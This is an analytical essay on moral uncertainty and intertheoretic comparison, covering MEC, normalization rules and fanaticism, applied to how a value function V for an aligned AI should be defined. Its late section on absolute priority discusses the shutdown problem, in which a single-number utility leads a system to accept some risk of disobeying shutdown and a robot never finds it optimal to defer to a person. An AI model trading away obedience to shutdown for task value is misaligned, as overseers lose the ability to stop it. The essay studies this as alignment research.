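Jacob Ross's method requires a pair of possibilities that two theories don't disagree about, and the chicken example has at least two such pairs. Both hypotheses imply that relieving the human is better than doing nothing, and both imply the same about relieving a chicken. The method yields human units if the human's relief is used as the point of agreement, and chicken units if the chicken's is used. But agreement about which option in each pair is better doesn't establish agreement about how much better it is.

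Tomasik's example of Jim has the same structure. Jim has a nearly painless childhood and dies of cancer at 23 after months of suffering. A traditional utilitarian thinks his life contained ten times as much happiness as suffering, and scores them +10 and −1. A negative utilitarian, who gives suffering more weight, thinks it contained ten times as much suffering as happiness. If both score the happiness +10, the negative utilitarian scores the suffering −100, and someone with equal credence in both views gives Jim's life an expected value of −40.5. If both score the suffering −1, the negative utilitarian scores the happiness +0.1, and the expected value is +4.05.

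Shiller proposes a stricter test, under which two theories assign the same amount of value to something only if they value it for exactly the same reasons. He compares hedonism with a variant that has the same implications as hedonism about pleasure and pain, for the same reasons, but also values personal autonomy. A natural way to compare them is to give pleasure and pain the same value in both theories. The value of autonomy then follows from how much pleasure is worth giving up for it under the variant.

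The test can also settle some versions of the chicken example. Suppose the equal hypothesis is that pain is bad because of how it feels. If the unequal hypothesis is that pain is bad for the same reason but chickens feel much less of it, then human pain has the same value under both hypotheses and the human unit is appropriate. If the unequal hypothesis is instead that pain is bad mainly because it interrupts a creature's plans, then the two hypotheses give different reasons for relieving a human's pain, so the test provides no unit.

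In 2018, the philosopher Christian Tarsney made a similarly limited proposal. He argued that some classes of theories share enough principles for precise comparisons within the class, even if comparisons between utilitarianism and Kantian ethics remain impossible. If two theories value the same good in the same way, that good can serve as their unit.

Carr objected that shared goods can yield inconsistent exchange rates when there are three theories. Suppose each theory values two goods:

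| | Pleasure | Knowledge | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Theory 2 | – | 1 | 1 |
| Theory 3 | 2 | – | 1 |

Theories 1 and 2 share only knowledge, and giving it the same value in both puts them on the scale in the table. Theories 2 and 3 share only beauty, and matching its value puts theory 3 on that scale too. But theories 1 and 3 share only pleasure, and a unit of it is worth 1 on theory 1 and 2 on theory 3. Halving theory 3's scores would make pleasure match, but then beauty would not. The three comparisons therefore conflict, although each looks reasonable by itself.

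Aboodi thinks that Tarsney's approach can still work if the significance of a shared good depends on the agent's evidence. An agent may have good reason to think that pleasure matters equally on theories 1 and 3, and much weaker reason to think that beauty matters equally on theories 2 and 3. She can then keep the comparison through pleasure and drop the one through beauty. This removes the inconsistency, but the shared good is then one piece of evidence about the rate, and she needs some way to weigh it against other evidence.

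A designer defining V should choose reference outcomes that all the views she takes seriously value for the same reasons. This may be possible if the views are all variants of hedonism, but there may be no such outcomes if they include hedonism, Kantian ethics and the Ten Commandments.

### Preferences over pairs of theory and outcome

An axiology is a theory about which options are morally better than others. MEC combines each axiology's scores to reach a verdict. In *Maximising Expected Value Under Axiological Uncertainty*, Riedener (2015) instead starts with verdicts about which options are better in light of a person's uncertainty, and asks what they imply about the scores.

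In Riedener's example, Red has one pill. He can use it to relieve Blue's mild pain or an animal's much greater pain, and he is unsure whether the animal's welfare matters. If a speciesist axiology is true, it is better to treat Blue. But it is still unclear which choice is better given Red's uncertainty, since treating Blue risks doing something comparatively bad. Riedener uses the term "uncertainty-relative value" for how good an option is given the agent's uncertainty.

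His Expected Value Theorem has two main conditions. The ranking by uncertainty-relative value must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the consistency rules behind the construction that turns a single theory's ranking of gambles into scores. It must also satisfy a Pareto condition, respecting unanimity among the axiologies. For instance, if one option is at least as good as another on every axiology and better on one that might be true, it must rank higher. If both conditions hold, one option is better than another, given the uncertainty, exactly when it has the higher expected value across axiologies.

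The common unit comes from considering gambles whose prizes are pairs of an axiology and an outcome, such as "the speciesist axiology is true and Blue gets the pill". The von Neumann–Morgenstern construction gives every pair a score on one scale, with only the usual freedom to rescale all the scores together. The Pareto condition ensures that, among pairs with the same axiology, the scores agree with that axiology's own ranking. Together, these give a version of each axiology's scores in a single unit.

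Suppose Red judges that the two uses of the pill would be equally good if the nonspeciesist axiology had a probability of 20%. Treating Blue is better by some amount d on the speciesist axiology, and treating the animal is better by some amount e on the nonspeciesist one. His judgment implies that 0.8 × d = 0.2 × e, so e is four times as large as d. This sets an exchange rate between the two axiologies that applies to every other choice he evaluates with them, including choices about which he has no firm opinion.

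This works only because the judgment specifies the probability. Red's choices alone would reveal only the product of his credence and the stakes, as with the theories behind V. His indifference would fit either a 20% credence in the nonspeciesist axiology with four times as much at stake, or a 50% credence with equal stakes.

For a gamble on the weather, an observer could separate Red's credences from the stakes by offering him side bets for money, if money was worth as much to him in the rain as in the sun. A prize with a constant value across axiologies is much harder to find, because axiologies assign different values to things. The observer can't vary the odds either, because nobody can toss a coin to determine whether speciesism is true. Red has to imagine having different credences and judge what would then be best.

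Riedener first treats the probabilities in this theorem as given. Later in the thesis, he argues that they need their own explanation and extends the theorem so that it no longer presupposes them. He also argues that axiologies can generally be compared, although some plausible ones may not be precisely comparable. A further extension covers those cases.

The theorem shows that consistent verdicts imply exchange rates, but not which verdicts are right. Riedener's 2019 article on constructivism offers an account of where those verdicts get their authority. Comparisons between theories result from ideally reasonable deliberation about what a person ought to do given her uncertainty, and don't hold independently of it. On this account, more is at stake for the chickens because reasonable deliberation favors helping them, not the other way around.

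This avoids mysterious facts about how much value one theory contains relative to another. It also means that expected value can't guide the deliberation that sets the rates. Someone who has no idea what to do about the chickens and the human can't work out what to do from the theorem alone, though she may be able to if she has a judgment about a different case involving the same two hypotheses. This makes the theorem useful as a test of consistency.

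*Decision under normative uncertainty* (Dietrich and Jabarian 2021) compares uncertainty about value with a thought experiment by the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose principles for a society without knowing who they will be in it. Someone in that position might have to compare being Ann and having a cup of tea with being Bob and having a concert ticket. Formally, being unsure whose values one will have is comparable to being unsure which values are correct.

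They also show that "maximize expected value" is ambiguous when the person is unsure about the facts as well. Suppose a gamble has an even chance of yielding an outcome worth 0 or one worth 100, and a safe option is worth 45. The person has equal credence in a cautious theory, which scores the gamble at 30, and a neutral theory, which scores it at 50. On the *ex ante* version, she averages the theories' scores for the gamble, gets 40 and takes the safe option. On the *ex post* version, she averages the scores of the final outcomes, gets 50 and gambles. The versions would agree here if both theories scored the gamble at the average value of its outcomes.

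A definition of V resolves this by specifying whether the function scores outcomes or actions. If it scores outcomes, the AI system then averages the scores, as in the *ex post* version. If it scores actions, the defining process can take its own attitude to risk into account. A shared unit isn't enough to resolve the problem, because all the numbers in the example already share one.

### What a person would want if a theory were true

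Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, takes the unit from the person's desires. He thinks MEC uses the wrong numbers. It takes the value that a theory assigns to an option, when it should take how much the person would want the option if she supposed that the theory was true. He writes this as d(A | T), and the person maximizes

ED(A) = Σⱼ P(Tⱼ) · d(A | Tⱼ).

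His example is a lottery winner who could donate to the Malaria Consortium, a highly effective charity, or give the money to relatives. She has a credence of 0.4 in an impartial theory, which scores the donation 1,000 and the gift 10, and 0.6 in a theory that favors family, which scores them 40 and 60. MEC favors the donation, with an expected score of 424 against 40 for the gift. But even if she were convinced of the impartial theory, she might not want the donation a hundred times as much as the gift. Suppose her desires would then be 60 for the donation and 40 for the gift, and 30 and 70 if she were convinced of the other theory. Weighting these desires by her credences favors the gift, by 58 to 42.

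Every number now measures the same thing, the strength of one person's desire. The method can even include theories that provide no scores. The Ten Commandments forbid lying without assigning a number to it, but someone can still ask how much she would want to tell a friend the painful truth about his singing if she accepted the commandments. Makins adds that a theory with enormous numbers no longer dominates automatically, because the person's desires need not be proportional to those numbers.

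Richard Bradley argues that it is confused to compare desires across suppositions. On his view, a supposition is a standpoint from which someone evaluates options, and she can compare two options only from the same standpoint. Makins replies that people compare beliefs across suppositions without difficulty. For example, we can ask whether rain in London is more likely, given rain in Leeds, than tuberculosis is, given a positive test. He thinks we can just as meaningfully ask whether someone would want to divert a runaway trolley, if utilitarianism were true, more than she would want to leave it alone, if Kant were right.

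The comparison with belief doesn't quite show that desires under different suppositions can be compared, because probabilities run from 0 to 1 under every supposition, while desires have no fixed endpoints. Makins also relies on the claim that desirability is a real psychological quantity. If it is, we might be able to compare a person's desires under two suppositions roughly as we compare her hunger on two different days.

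Makins is concerned with instrumental rationality, which means pursuing one's ends effectively, whatever they are. Someone who cares little about morality can have weak suppositional desires for moral options and still be rational in this sense, although others may criticize her morally. Her exchange rate between moral theories reflects how much she cares about each theory's demands, so it can't show how much is morally at stake.

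Preferences also don't help a person who is unsure of her own. Tomasik quotes a 2013 example from Alex Mennen. Someone prefers C to B and B to A. She thinks it equally likely that her preference for C over A is 2 times or 10 times as strong as her preference for B over A. She must choose between B for certain and a lottery with a 20% chance of C and an 80% chance of A. If she scores A at 0 and B at 1, the lottery has an expected value of 1.2, so she should take it. If she keeps A at 0 but scores C at 1, the lottery has an expected value of 0.2 and B has an expected value of 0.3, so she should take B.

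In the 2013 LessWrong exchange about averaging uncertain scales, one commenter found that the result depends on which theory is held fixed. The commenter also saw a regress, because a person who is unsure of the rates needs further rates to combine her guesses, and she may be unsure of those too.

The post's author replied that a person who truly had no preference about the scales could use any of them. If she felt uneasy about some, she did have a preference and should use it directly. This fairly describes someone with a clear reaction to each case, but it is less helpful for someone who feels uneasy about every scale, as people commonly do in the chicken example.

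A designer could still use her preferences to choose reference outcomes for V. If she would help the ten chickens when the two hypotheses were equally likely, she has a reason to define V in human units, and if she would help the human, she has a reason to define it in chicken units. Two designers with the same moral credences could therefore write different definitions, and on Makins's account both could be rational. Their definitions would reflect what they want and would not be evidence of how much a chicken's pain matters.

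## How the form of the output decides between moral theories

Besides a unit of value, the designer of V has to choose what the defining process returns, which could be the best option, a ranking of all the options, or a number between 0 and 1 for each option. Each choice makes an AI system that maximizes the expected value of V follow a different rule for moral uncertainty, even if the designer was thinking only about the format.

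### Four instructions and their winners

Suppose a system must choose between options A, B and C, and is uncertain which of three moral views the process would endorse. Each view's scores run from 0 for its worst option to 1 for its best.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights view (40%) | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Welfare view (35%) | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Equality view (25%) | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

The next table gives each option's expected value under four possible instructions to the process. The system's beliefs about ethics are the same in every row.

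| Instruction to the process | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the best option 1 and the others 0 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 | A |
| Give the options 2, 1 and 0 in order of rank | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.95 | B |
| Give the best option 1, the worst 0, and the other a score in between | 0.40 | 0.325 | 0.575 | C |
| Use a common unit, in which the rights view has five times as much at stake as the others | 2.00 | 0.485 | 0.575 | A |

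If the best option scores 1 and every other option scores 0, an option's expected value is the probability that the process would put it first. Philosophers call this rule My Favorite Option. Unlike My Favorite Theory, it selects the same option however finely someone divides the theories. If the rights view were split into two similar views with 20% each, A would still have a 40% chance of being best. But the rule doesn't count how options rank below first place, and here it selects A, which comes last on both of the other views.

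Scoring by rank produces the Borda rule, named after a voting method devised by the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. B wins because it never comes last. MacAskill and colleagues recommend this rule for theories that only rank options, and they illustrate it with a judge called Julia. She can acquit a defendant, convict him or order a retrial. She is confident that he is innocent, but a crowd outside will riot and kill several people if she acquits him. She has 35% credence in a view that ranks conviction first and acquittal last, 34% in one that ranks a retrial first and conviction last, and 31% in one that ranks acquittal first and conviction last. Under My Favorite Option, she should convict a man she believes is innocent, because conviction has the highest chance of being the best option, even though that chance is only 35%. The Borda rule instead favors the retrial,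 which all three views rank first or second.

The instruction to use the whole range from 0 to 1 produces a rule that the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed in 2000, which treats the gap between the best and worst options as equally large on every theory. C wins under this rule because it is almost as good as B on the equality view and much better on the welfare view. The ranks don't show the sizes of these differences.

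The last row shows MEC with a common unit. A wins if the stakes for the rights view are more than about 1.44 times the stakes for each of the other views.

Limiting V to numbers between 0 and 1, as QACI does, isn't enough to produce Lockhart's rule. A process that endorsed the rights view might return 0.51, 0.501 and 0.5, which would give that view a hundredth of the influence it has in the table. Lockhart's rule follows only if the definition requires the process to use both ends of the range, or if the people in the process would do so anyway, perhaps to gain influence.

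A further difficulty is that ranks depend on what counts as a separate option. Suppose the system discovers a slightly worse version of C, which ranks just below C on every view. With ranks now running from 3 to 0, B's expected score is 1.90 and C's is 1.95, so C wins, even though the only change is the addition of a worse version of C. An AI usually has a vast number of near-identical options, such as the same plan carried out a second later, so a definition based on ranks would need a rule for counting them.

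### Equal range and equal variance

Lockhart defended equal ranges as a kind of fairness between theories, like counting every vote equally no matter how strongly the voters feel. Andrew Sepielli objected that the choice of range is arbitrary, since one could just as well equalize the gap between the best option and the average one. He also pointed out that we can be unfair to people but not to theories, so if a theory implies that little is at stake, we should represent it that way. MacAskill and colleagues accept the second point for theories that can be compared. Where no fact determines how two theories compare, they think it is reasonable to give equally probable theories equal influence.

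They also think Lockhart's rule fails to do this. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, a 2020 paper by MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, gives the example of Sophie. She has 1% credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. If both theories have the same range over all possible options, the lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as billions of lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so she should tell the truth, even if her credence in absolutism is only 0.000001%.

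A weakness of Lockhart's rule is that the range depends only on the two most extreme options. The paper favors equalizing the variance, which is the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, measures how spread out the scores are. In the example with A, B and C, all three views have the same variance, so C still wins. The two rules weight theories differently when one theory has a few extreme outliers. Suppose there are 1,000 options. An absolutist theory gives half of them 1 and half of them 0, while a utilitarian theory gives one paradise 1, one catastrophe 0 and everything else about 0.5. The ranges are equal, but the standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.022. Compared with Lockhart's rule, equalizing the variance therefore gives the utilitarian theory's differences about 22 times as much weight relative to the absolutist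 theory's.

One argument for using the variance is geometric. A theory that gives every option the same score has no influence on a choice, so we might measure a theory's influence by how far its scores are from being uniform. With two options, a theory's scores are the coordinates of a point on a plane, and theories with uniform scores lie on the diagonal. A theory with scores of 4 and 1 is three times as far from the diagonal as one with scores of 3 and 4. For any finite number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores, so equal distances mean equal variances.

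This depends on measuring distance in a straight line. If distance instead means the largest difference on any single option, the same argument supports Lockhart's rule. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord find straight-line distance the most natural but grant that it isn't obviously correct. They also give a second argument for equal variance, based on voting power. It requires that a tiny increase in an agent's credence in a theory improve her expected decisions, as measured by that theory, by the same amount whichever theory it is. Given some assumptions about her ignorance of what she will face, only equal variance meets this requirement. But if we count only the chance of changing the decision, and not how much the change matters, a different rule follows. Equal influence therefore excludes some rules without clearly selecting one.

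A designer could require V to have a variance of 1, but she would have to specify a set of options and how much weight each one gets. The paper suggests weighting each option by the probability that the decision-maker gave to facing it before she had any evidence. Calculating a variance over everything she might ever do is hard for a person, but it would be easy for a process with an unlimited computer once the definition supplied the weights.

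Rescaling also discards information, which is a more serious problem. Suppose the people in the process reflect for a very long time and conclude that most choices matter very little. If the definition rescales their scores to a standard variance, the system can't learn this from V. Giving theories equal influence was a substitute for missing facts about how they compare, and it may be unnecessary if the people in the process can report how much is at stake.

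### Sequences of choices

A definition that equalizes ranges or variances can set the scales once, over all possible options, or reset them for each choice. Resetting has the strange effect that losing an option the system wasn't going to take can change its choice. With A, B and C available, Lockhart's rule selects C. If A becomes unavailable and the process rescales the remaining scores, B gets 1 on the rights and equality views and wins by 0.65 to 0.35.

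Resetting can also lead to cyclical preferences. In *Moral Uncertainty*, a manager called Jason is choosing between three job applicants, X (a single mother with no other prospects), Y (a well-qualified graduate) and Z (a young man from a poor background). Jason has 30% credence in a view that ranks them X, Y, Z, 30% in one that ranks them Y, Z, X, and 40% in one that ranks them Z, X, Y. When he compares only two applicants, resetting makes the gap between them equally large on every view, so he should prefer the one who is more likely to be the better choice. He should therefore prefer X to Y (70%), Y to Z (60%) and Z to X (70%).

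*Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson 2022) describes a worse problem. A woman gives two theories equal credence. She knows that a new argument will soon raise her credence in one of them to, say, 60%, but she doesn't know which one. What she learns will also determine which of two choices she faces.

| | Value on theory 1 | Value on theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Argument supports theory 1: partisan option | 5 | 1 |
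| Argument supports theory 1: compromise | 4 | 4 |
| Argument supports theory 2: partisan option | 1 | 5 |
| Argument supports theory 2: compromise | 4 | 4 |

Under My Favorite Theory, My Favorite Option and the Borda rule, she should take the partisan option in both cases, because the more probable theory favors it. The same is true under equal range and equal variance if she resets the scales for each choice. If theory 1 is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument will support it, so the partisan policy has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on that theory. Always taking the compromise has a value of 4. The figures are the same on theory 2. She can therefore be certain in advance that, on whichever theory is true, the partisan policy has a lower expected value than always taking the compromise. Gustafsson never compares the theories with each other, since each average uses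 only one theory's numbers.

Gustafsson gives another version in which a chance event determines her choice, which may seem less contrived than making it depend on what she learns. The recommended policy still does worse on both theories, by 5.3 to 6 with the same credences. She could avoid the problem by making a plan at the start and sticking to it, but she would then have to ignore the new moral argument.

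MEC avoids the problem if the exchange rate stays constant. Let one unit on theory 2 be worth k units on theory 1. When the argument supports theory 1, that theory favors the partisan option by 1 unit, and theory 2 favors the compromise by 3 of its own units. She then takes the partisan option only if 0.6 is greater than 0.4 × 3k, so k must be below 0.5. In the other case, she takes it only if k is above 2. No single rate leads her to take it in both cases. Gustafsson suspects that all exchange rates are arbitrary but suggests that using a constant one might still be the best approach.

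The argument doesn't affect a system that maximizes V if the definition fixes V's numbers once, for use in every choice. If one plan has a higher expected value than another on every complete hypothesis about V, it also has a higher expected value when the system averages over the hypotheses. And if the system updates its beliefs by the usual rules of probability, the choices with the highest expected value after each piece of news together form a plan that had the highest expected value beforehand. Both results hold however arbitrary V's scale is.

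The system's exchange rate between moral theories can still change as it learns about the process. Suppose the new argument also showed that the process would use a scale three times as large for whichever theory the argument supports. The system would then take the partisan option in both cases. In the theories' standard scores, this policy still gets 3.4, while the compromise gets 4. In V's numbers, given that the process endorses theory 1, the policy gets 0.6 × 3 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 9.4, and the compromise gets 8.8. Whether the policy is a mistake depends on whether the larger scale reflects something important or is a quirk of the process.

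A system would be vulnerable to Gustafsson's argument if it repeatedly used a definition under which the process scores only the currently available actions, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Christiano's approval-directed agent would have the same weakness if the overseer, Hugh, rated each action relative to the available alternatives. QACI avoids this weakness because the AI acts only once.

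A fixed function doesn't guarantee sensible choices if the agent's credences change for reasons other than evidence. *Accounting for Context* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with human values, shows that MEC may violate the weak Pareto property when an agent's credences in ethical theories depend on the context. This property requires the agent to prefer one option to another if every theory ranks it higher.

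### Values without an upper limit

Total utilitarianism has no best possible outcome, because adding another happy person always makes the world better. But a V between 0 and 1 has an upper limit. Multiplying an unlimited scale by a positive number and adding a constant leaves it unlimited, so no such V can agree with total utilitarianism about every gamble.

If physics limits the number of lives to, say, 10³⁰, the process can give that many lives a score of 1 and score smaller numbers in proportion. Saving a billion lives then scores 10⁻²¹. Suppose a system is 99.9% confident that the process would endorse total utilitarianism and score outcomes this way, and has 0.1% credence in a view on which breaking a certain promise lowers the score by 0.01 and saving lives makes no difference. If saving a billion people requires breaking the promise, breaking it lowers the expected score by 0.001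 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵. This is about 10¹⁶ times as much as saving the lives raises it, so the system keeps the promise.

A curve can restore some of the lost influence. If saving n lives scores n/(n + 10⁹), saving a billion people scores 0.5, and the system breaks the promise to save them. But saving a thousand people scores only about 10⁻⁶, so the system would still let a thousand people die to keep the promise. The designer could replace the billion in the formula with a smaller number, but the curve would then flatten sooner.

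The curve also makes the system risk-averse. Saving a billion people for certain scores 0.5, while an even chance of saving a trillion or nobody has an expected score of about 0.4995. The system therefore takes the certain billion, although the gamble would save 500 times as many people on average. A total utilitarian would gamble, so the system is acting on a different moral view from the one it predicts the process would endorse.

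On a limited scale, the importance of a decision can depend on the past, which MacAskill and colleagues mention as another oddity of such scales. Suppose n is the number of people who ever live, and 100 billion already have. Another billion lives then raise the score by about 0.0001, whereas they would have raised it by 0.5 if nobody had lived before.

This is an objection only when the people in the process reject the idea that each additional life matters less, but distort their scores anyway because the definition doesn't allow larger numbers.

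### Fanaticism

The opposite danger, which philosophers call fanaticism, is that a theory with very low credence determines almost every decision because it assigns enormous stakes. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that would mildly harm someone. He is 99% confident in utilitarianism and has 1% credence in a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. Since 1% of infinity is still infinite, under MEC he should not lie.

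Doug's situation is even worse, because he should also have some credence in a theory on which it is infinitely wrong to let the ten people die. Both options then risk infinite wrongness, and their expected values are undefined. MacAskill and colleagues reject the suggestion that he should give such theories zero credence. If God's voice announced that lying was absolutely wrong, for example, he should take that as evidence for such a theory. They argue that the same problem arises for factual uncertainty, since someone might give a small probability to an infinitely good heaven that only churchgoers can enter. This makes it a general problem for decision theory but doesn't solve it. *Accounting for Context* still lists the disproportionate influence of low-credence theories among the challenges it leaves unaddressed.

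For a system that maximizes V, a fanatical hypothesis is a prediction that the process would return a huge number. If V has no upper limit, even a credence of 10⁻¹² that some action scores 10¹⁵ adds 1,000 to that action's expected value. If V is limited to the range from 0 to 1, a hypothesis with credence c can contribute at most c to the difference in expected value between two options, so Doug's 1% credence in absolutism can contribute at most 0.01.

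But this limits only the absolute size of the contribution. In the example of the broken promise, a view with 0.1% credence prevailed over one with 99.9%, even though every score was between 0 and 1. A bounded scale prevents fanaticism only if the more probable views use a reasonable share of the range in ordinary choices. That depends on where the process places the endpoints. If 1 stands for the best outcome available this year instead of the best outcome physics allows, saving a billion people might score close to 1, but the process would have no room to distinguish greater achievements later.

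### Theories that only rank options

Some moral theories may rank options without saying how much better one is than another. In *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, Carr distinguishes the "easy problem" of finding a common scale for theories that have numerical scores from the "hard problem" of combining those theories with ones that have none. Suppose one theory scores option A at −83 and option B at 23, while another only ranks A above B. No exchange rate would help, because the second theory has no scores to convert.

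If the process endorsed a theory of this kind and the definition required numbers, the process would have to invent them. Carr thinks that rank scores, the obvious choice, misrepresent the theory. For example, if donating $5,000 to a malaria charity scores 3, donating $4,999 scores 2 and bombing a school scores 1, the scores imply that withholding one dollar is as large a step down as going from the smaller donation to the bombing. The theory doesn't compare the sizes of these steps.

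Carr takes the example as a reason to doubt that any credible theory is merely ordinal, because an adequate theory should imply that the bombing is far worse than either donation. It seems more plausible that a theory might have imprecise values. Carr compares this to the latitude of Chile, which is a range from 17 to 56 degrees south rather than a single number. A set of value functions can represent such a theory, which then implies only what holds under every function in the set.

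Combining two imprecise theories raises a new difficulty, because nothing in the theories seems to determine how to pair their value functions. In one of Carr's examples, an agent gives two theories equal credence, and each theory has two value functions. To average them, she has to pair each function from one theory with a function from the other. With one pairing, the expected values are 4.5 and 0 for option A and 1 and 2 for option B, so each option is best on one of the two combined functions. With the other pairing, A gets 2.5 and 2 and B gets 1.5 both times, so A is better on both. A common rule permits any option that is best on at least one combined function, so the agent may choose B under the first pairing but not the second.

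Carr's solution again uses hypotheses about the value of the options themselves, whatever that value is. Each hypothesis is an ordered list of value functions, and the agent combines the lists position by position. Because she builds the hypotheses in relation to one another, she decides what each position means.

V could also return an ordered list of numbers for each option. The system could then average the first entry across all its hypotheses, then the second, and so on. The format would determine which functions are averaged together, just as a single numerical output determines the scale. But the designer would have to tell the people in the process what each position stands for. Otherwise, the pairing would depend on how they happened to order their answers. The system would also need a rule for choosing when different entries favor different options. If the people in the process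 endorsed a truly ordinal theory, the theory's possible scores would have no limits, and Carr notes that most of the available rules would then forbid very little.

### Incomparable values

People can also think that neither of two options is better and that the two aren't equally good. One sign of this is that a small improvement to one option doesn't settle the choice. In Carr's example, someone torn between a Taiwanese and an Indian restaurant would still be torn if the Taiwanese restaurant offered a $1 discount. If the two restaurants were exactly tied, the discount would decide it. Giving each option a single number can represent a tie but not this kind of conflict.

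*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) examines what happens when people have to choose anyway. In the paper's model, a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences, which it learns from her choices. It can act immediately, do nothing, or defer to her. She has two utility functions and, when forced to choose, combines them with a weight that varies a little from one occasion to the next. Suppose option X is better by 1 on the first function and option Y is better by 1 on the second. If the first function has a weight of 0.55, X is ahead by 0.1, but if its weight is 0.45, Y is ahead by the same amount. She therefore sometimes picks X and sometimes Y.

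The robot interprets this as error. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot that relies on a single best estimate of her preferences, without representing its uncertainty, will then never find it optimal to defer to her. The result changes if she can answer that the options are incomparable and the robot learns a list of utility functions. If she is otherwise rational, deferring is then never worse than the robot's other actions on all of her functions. Benavoli and colleagues point out that companies usually train language models on forced choices between two answers, and call the current alignment procedure "flawed from the start".

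A definition of V that accepts only one number per option puts the people in the process in a similar position. If they think that knowledge and pleasure are incomparable, they must still choose a weight, and V will depend on the one they happen to choose. A system that expects a weight of 0.45 or 0.55 with equal probability will treat X and Y as tied, so the smallest additional benefit to either will decide between them. The system cannot represent the possibility that these people would have preferred to leave the question open.

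Allowing incomparability creates a different problem, which MacAskill and colleagues call infectious incomparability. Suppose someone has 99.99% credence in utilitarianism and 0.01% in a view on which one person's welfare can never be compared with another's. She can save a hundred lives or prevent a stranger's headache. One natural approach is to fill in the missing comparisons in every possible way and accept a verdict only if it holds in every case. But some ways of filling them in make the headache a trillion times as important as the lives, so the 0.01% credence is enough to prevent any verdict.

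MacAskill and colleagues respond by giving every completed version of the view the same variance as utilitarianism, so that no version can have such large stakes. Restricting V to values between 0 and 1 has a similar effect. If saving the hundred lives has a value near 1 under utilitarianism and preventing the headache has a value near 0, the other view can reduce a gap of about 0.9999 by at most 0.0001, so saving the lives still ranks higher.

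### Values that take absolute priority

Some values are supposed to outweigh any amount of others. Mathematicians call a scale Archimedean if enough small amounts always add up to more than any large one. Ordinary numbers have this property, and Benavoli and colleagues argue that it makes them unsuitable for one of the most basic requirements for safe AI. The requirement is that a system should shut down when a person tells it to, should not cause its own shutdown otherwise, and should do its task well in the meantime.

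They assume that the value of obeying the shutdown instruction and the value of the task don't depend on each other. The system's utility is then the value of the task plus a bonus for obeying. The bonus must be larger than anything the system could gain by disobeying. If each task is worth up to 10, a bonus of 25 is enough for two tasks but not for three, and there may be no limit on the number of tasks. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because every obedient action would be infinitely good and the system couldn't tell a useful one from a useless one.

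Their solution gives each action a pair of numbers, first 1 or 0 for obedience and then the value of the task. The system compares task values only if the obedience scores are equal, much as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only if the first letters match. An action that scores (1, 8) is better than one that scores (1, 3), and both are better than (0, 1,000,000). *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions a related assumption, arguing that an agent that cares about respecting human preferences is unlikely to be indifferent to whether it tries to avoid orders.

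If V returned only one number, the system would accept some risk of disobedience in exchange for completing its task. With a bonus of 1,000 for obedience and a task worth 1, it would accept any additional risk below 0.1%. The system would accept no additional risk if V returned pairs. But Benavoli and colleagues note that driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a robot that gave absolute priority to not killing might refuse to fetch coffee by car. They think absolute priority is more manageable for shutdown, because the instruction is relatively clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences.

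A system that is unsure what the process would return may be unsure which actions the process would classify as avoiding shutdown, as well as what the consequences of its actions would be. Two plans will then rarely have exactly the same expected score for obedience, and even a difference of one part in a trillion would outweigh any difference in how useful they are. The designer could tell the system to ignore differences smaller than one in a million. But a system that took a risk just below that threshold in each of a million separate choices would have about a 63% chance of disobeying at least once.

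## Who sets the scale inside the defining process

Even if a definition fixes a unit, such as a day of moderate pain, someone in the defining process must decide how much everything else is worth in that unit. Most of the alignment proposals don't fix a unit, so the scale comes from whoever produces the output, such as Christiano's civilization with the unlimited computer, the last of his delegates, or, in QACI, a person with about a week to answer a question.

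### Deliberators who agree on a theory

Suppose these people deliberate for ten thousand years and all become certain of one theory. Every positive affine transformation of its scores leads to the same choices, so the theory gives them no reason to prefer one scale over another. They might keep their scores between 0.4 and 0.6 because they distrust extreme numbers, or use the whole range from 0 to 1 because it looks tidier.

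Their choice of scale still affects an AI that doesn't know what they concluded. In the earlier example, option A won when the second view gave A and B scores of 0.2 and 0.4, and B won when the scores were 0.1 and 0.5. People who held that view would want B in either case and might pick one pair of scores over the other without thinking about it.

To choose a scale for a reason, those inside the process would have to compare their theory with theories they have rejected. Convinced hedonists would have to ask how much self-realization would have mattered if hedonism had been false, which is Hudson's question about hedons and reals. Their certainty doesn't make the question easier, and it means they don't need an answer themselves, so they may never raise it unless the definition requires them to.

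This weakens the moral authority of the scale. The diner's exchange rate had no authority because she could just as easily have stipulated another. In this case, a wise and unanimous civilization used its wisdom to choose the theory, but it may have set the scale only by following its usual notation, so the rate may have less authority than its source suggests.

### Deliberators who remain uncertain

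Suppose the deliberators end up 70% confident in one theory and 30% confident in another, and the definition requires a single number for each option. The AI could avoid comparing the theories by treating V as a quantity to predict, but V is whatever the deliberators return, so they would only be predicting their own decision. They have to compare the theories themselves, as the diner does, though they have more time and better sources.

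The people inside the defining process could pass the question on, as QACI and Christiano's later proposal both allow. But someone must eventually stop delegating and define V, or it takes a default value such as 0 and expresses no moral view. If that person is certain of a moral theory, they can choose any scale for it. If they are uncertain, they need a rule such as MEC, with an exchange rate that someone has to choose.

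The designer no longer has to choose the rule herself, and the deliberators may choose better than she would have. But they still have to compare the theories, and she can't inspect how they do it.

### Averaging over hypotheses about the process

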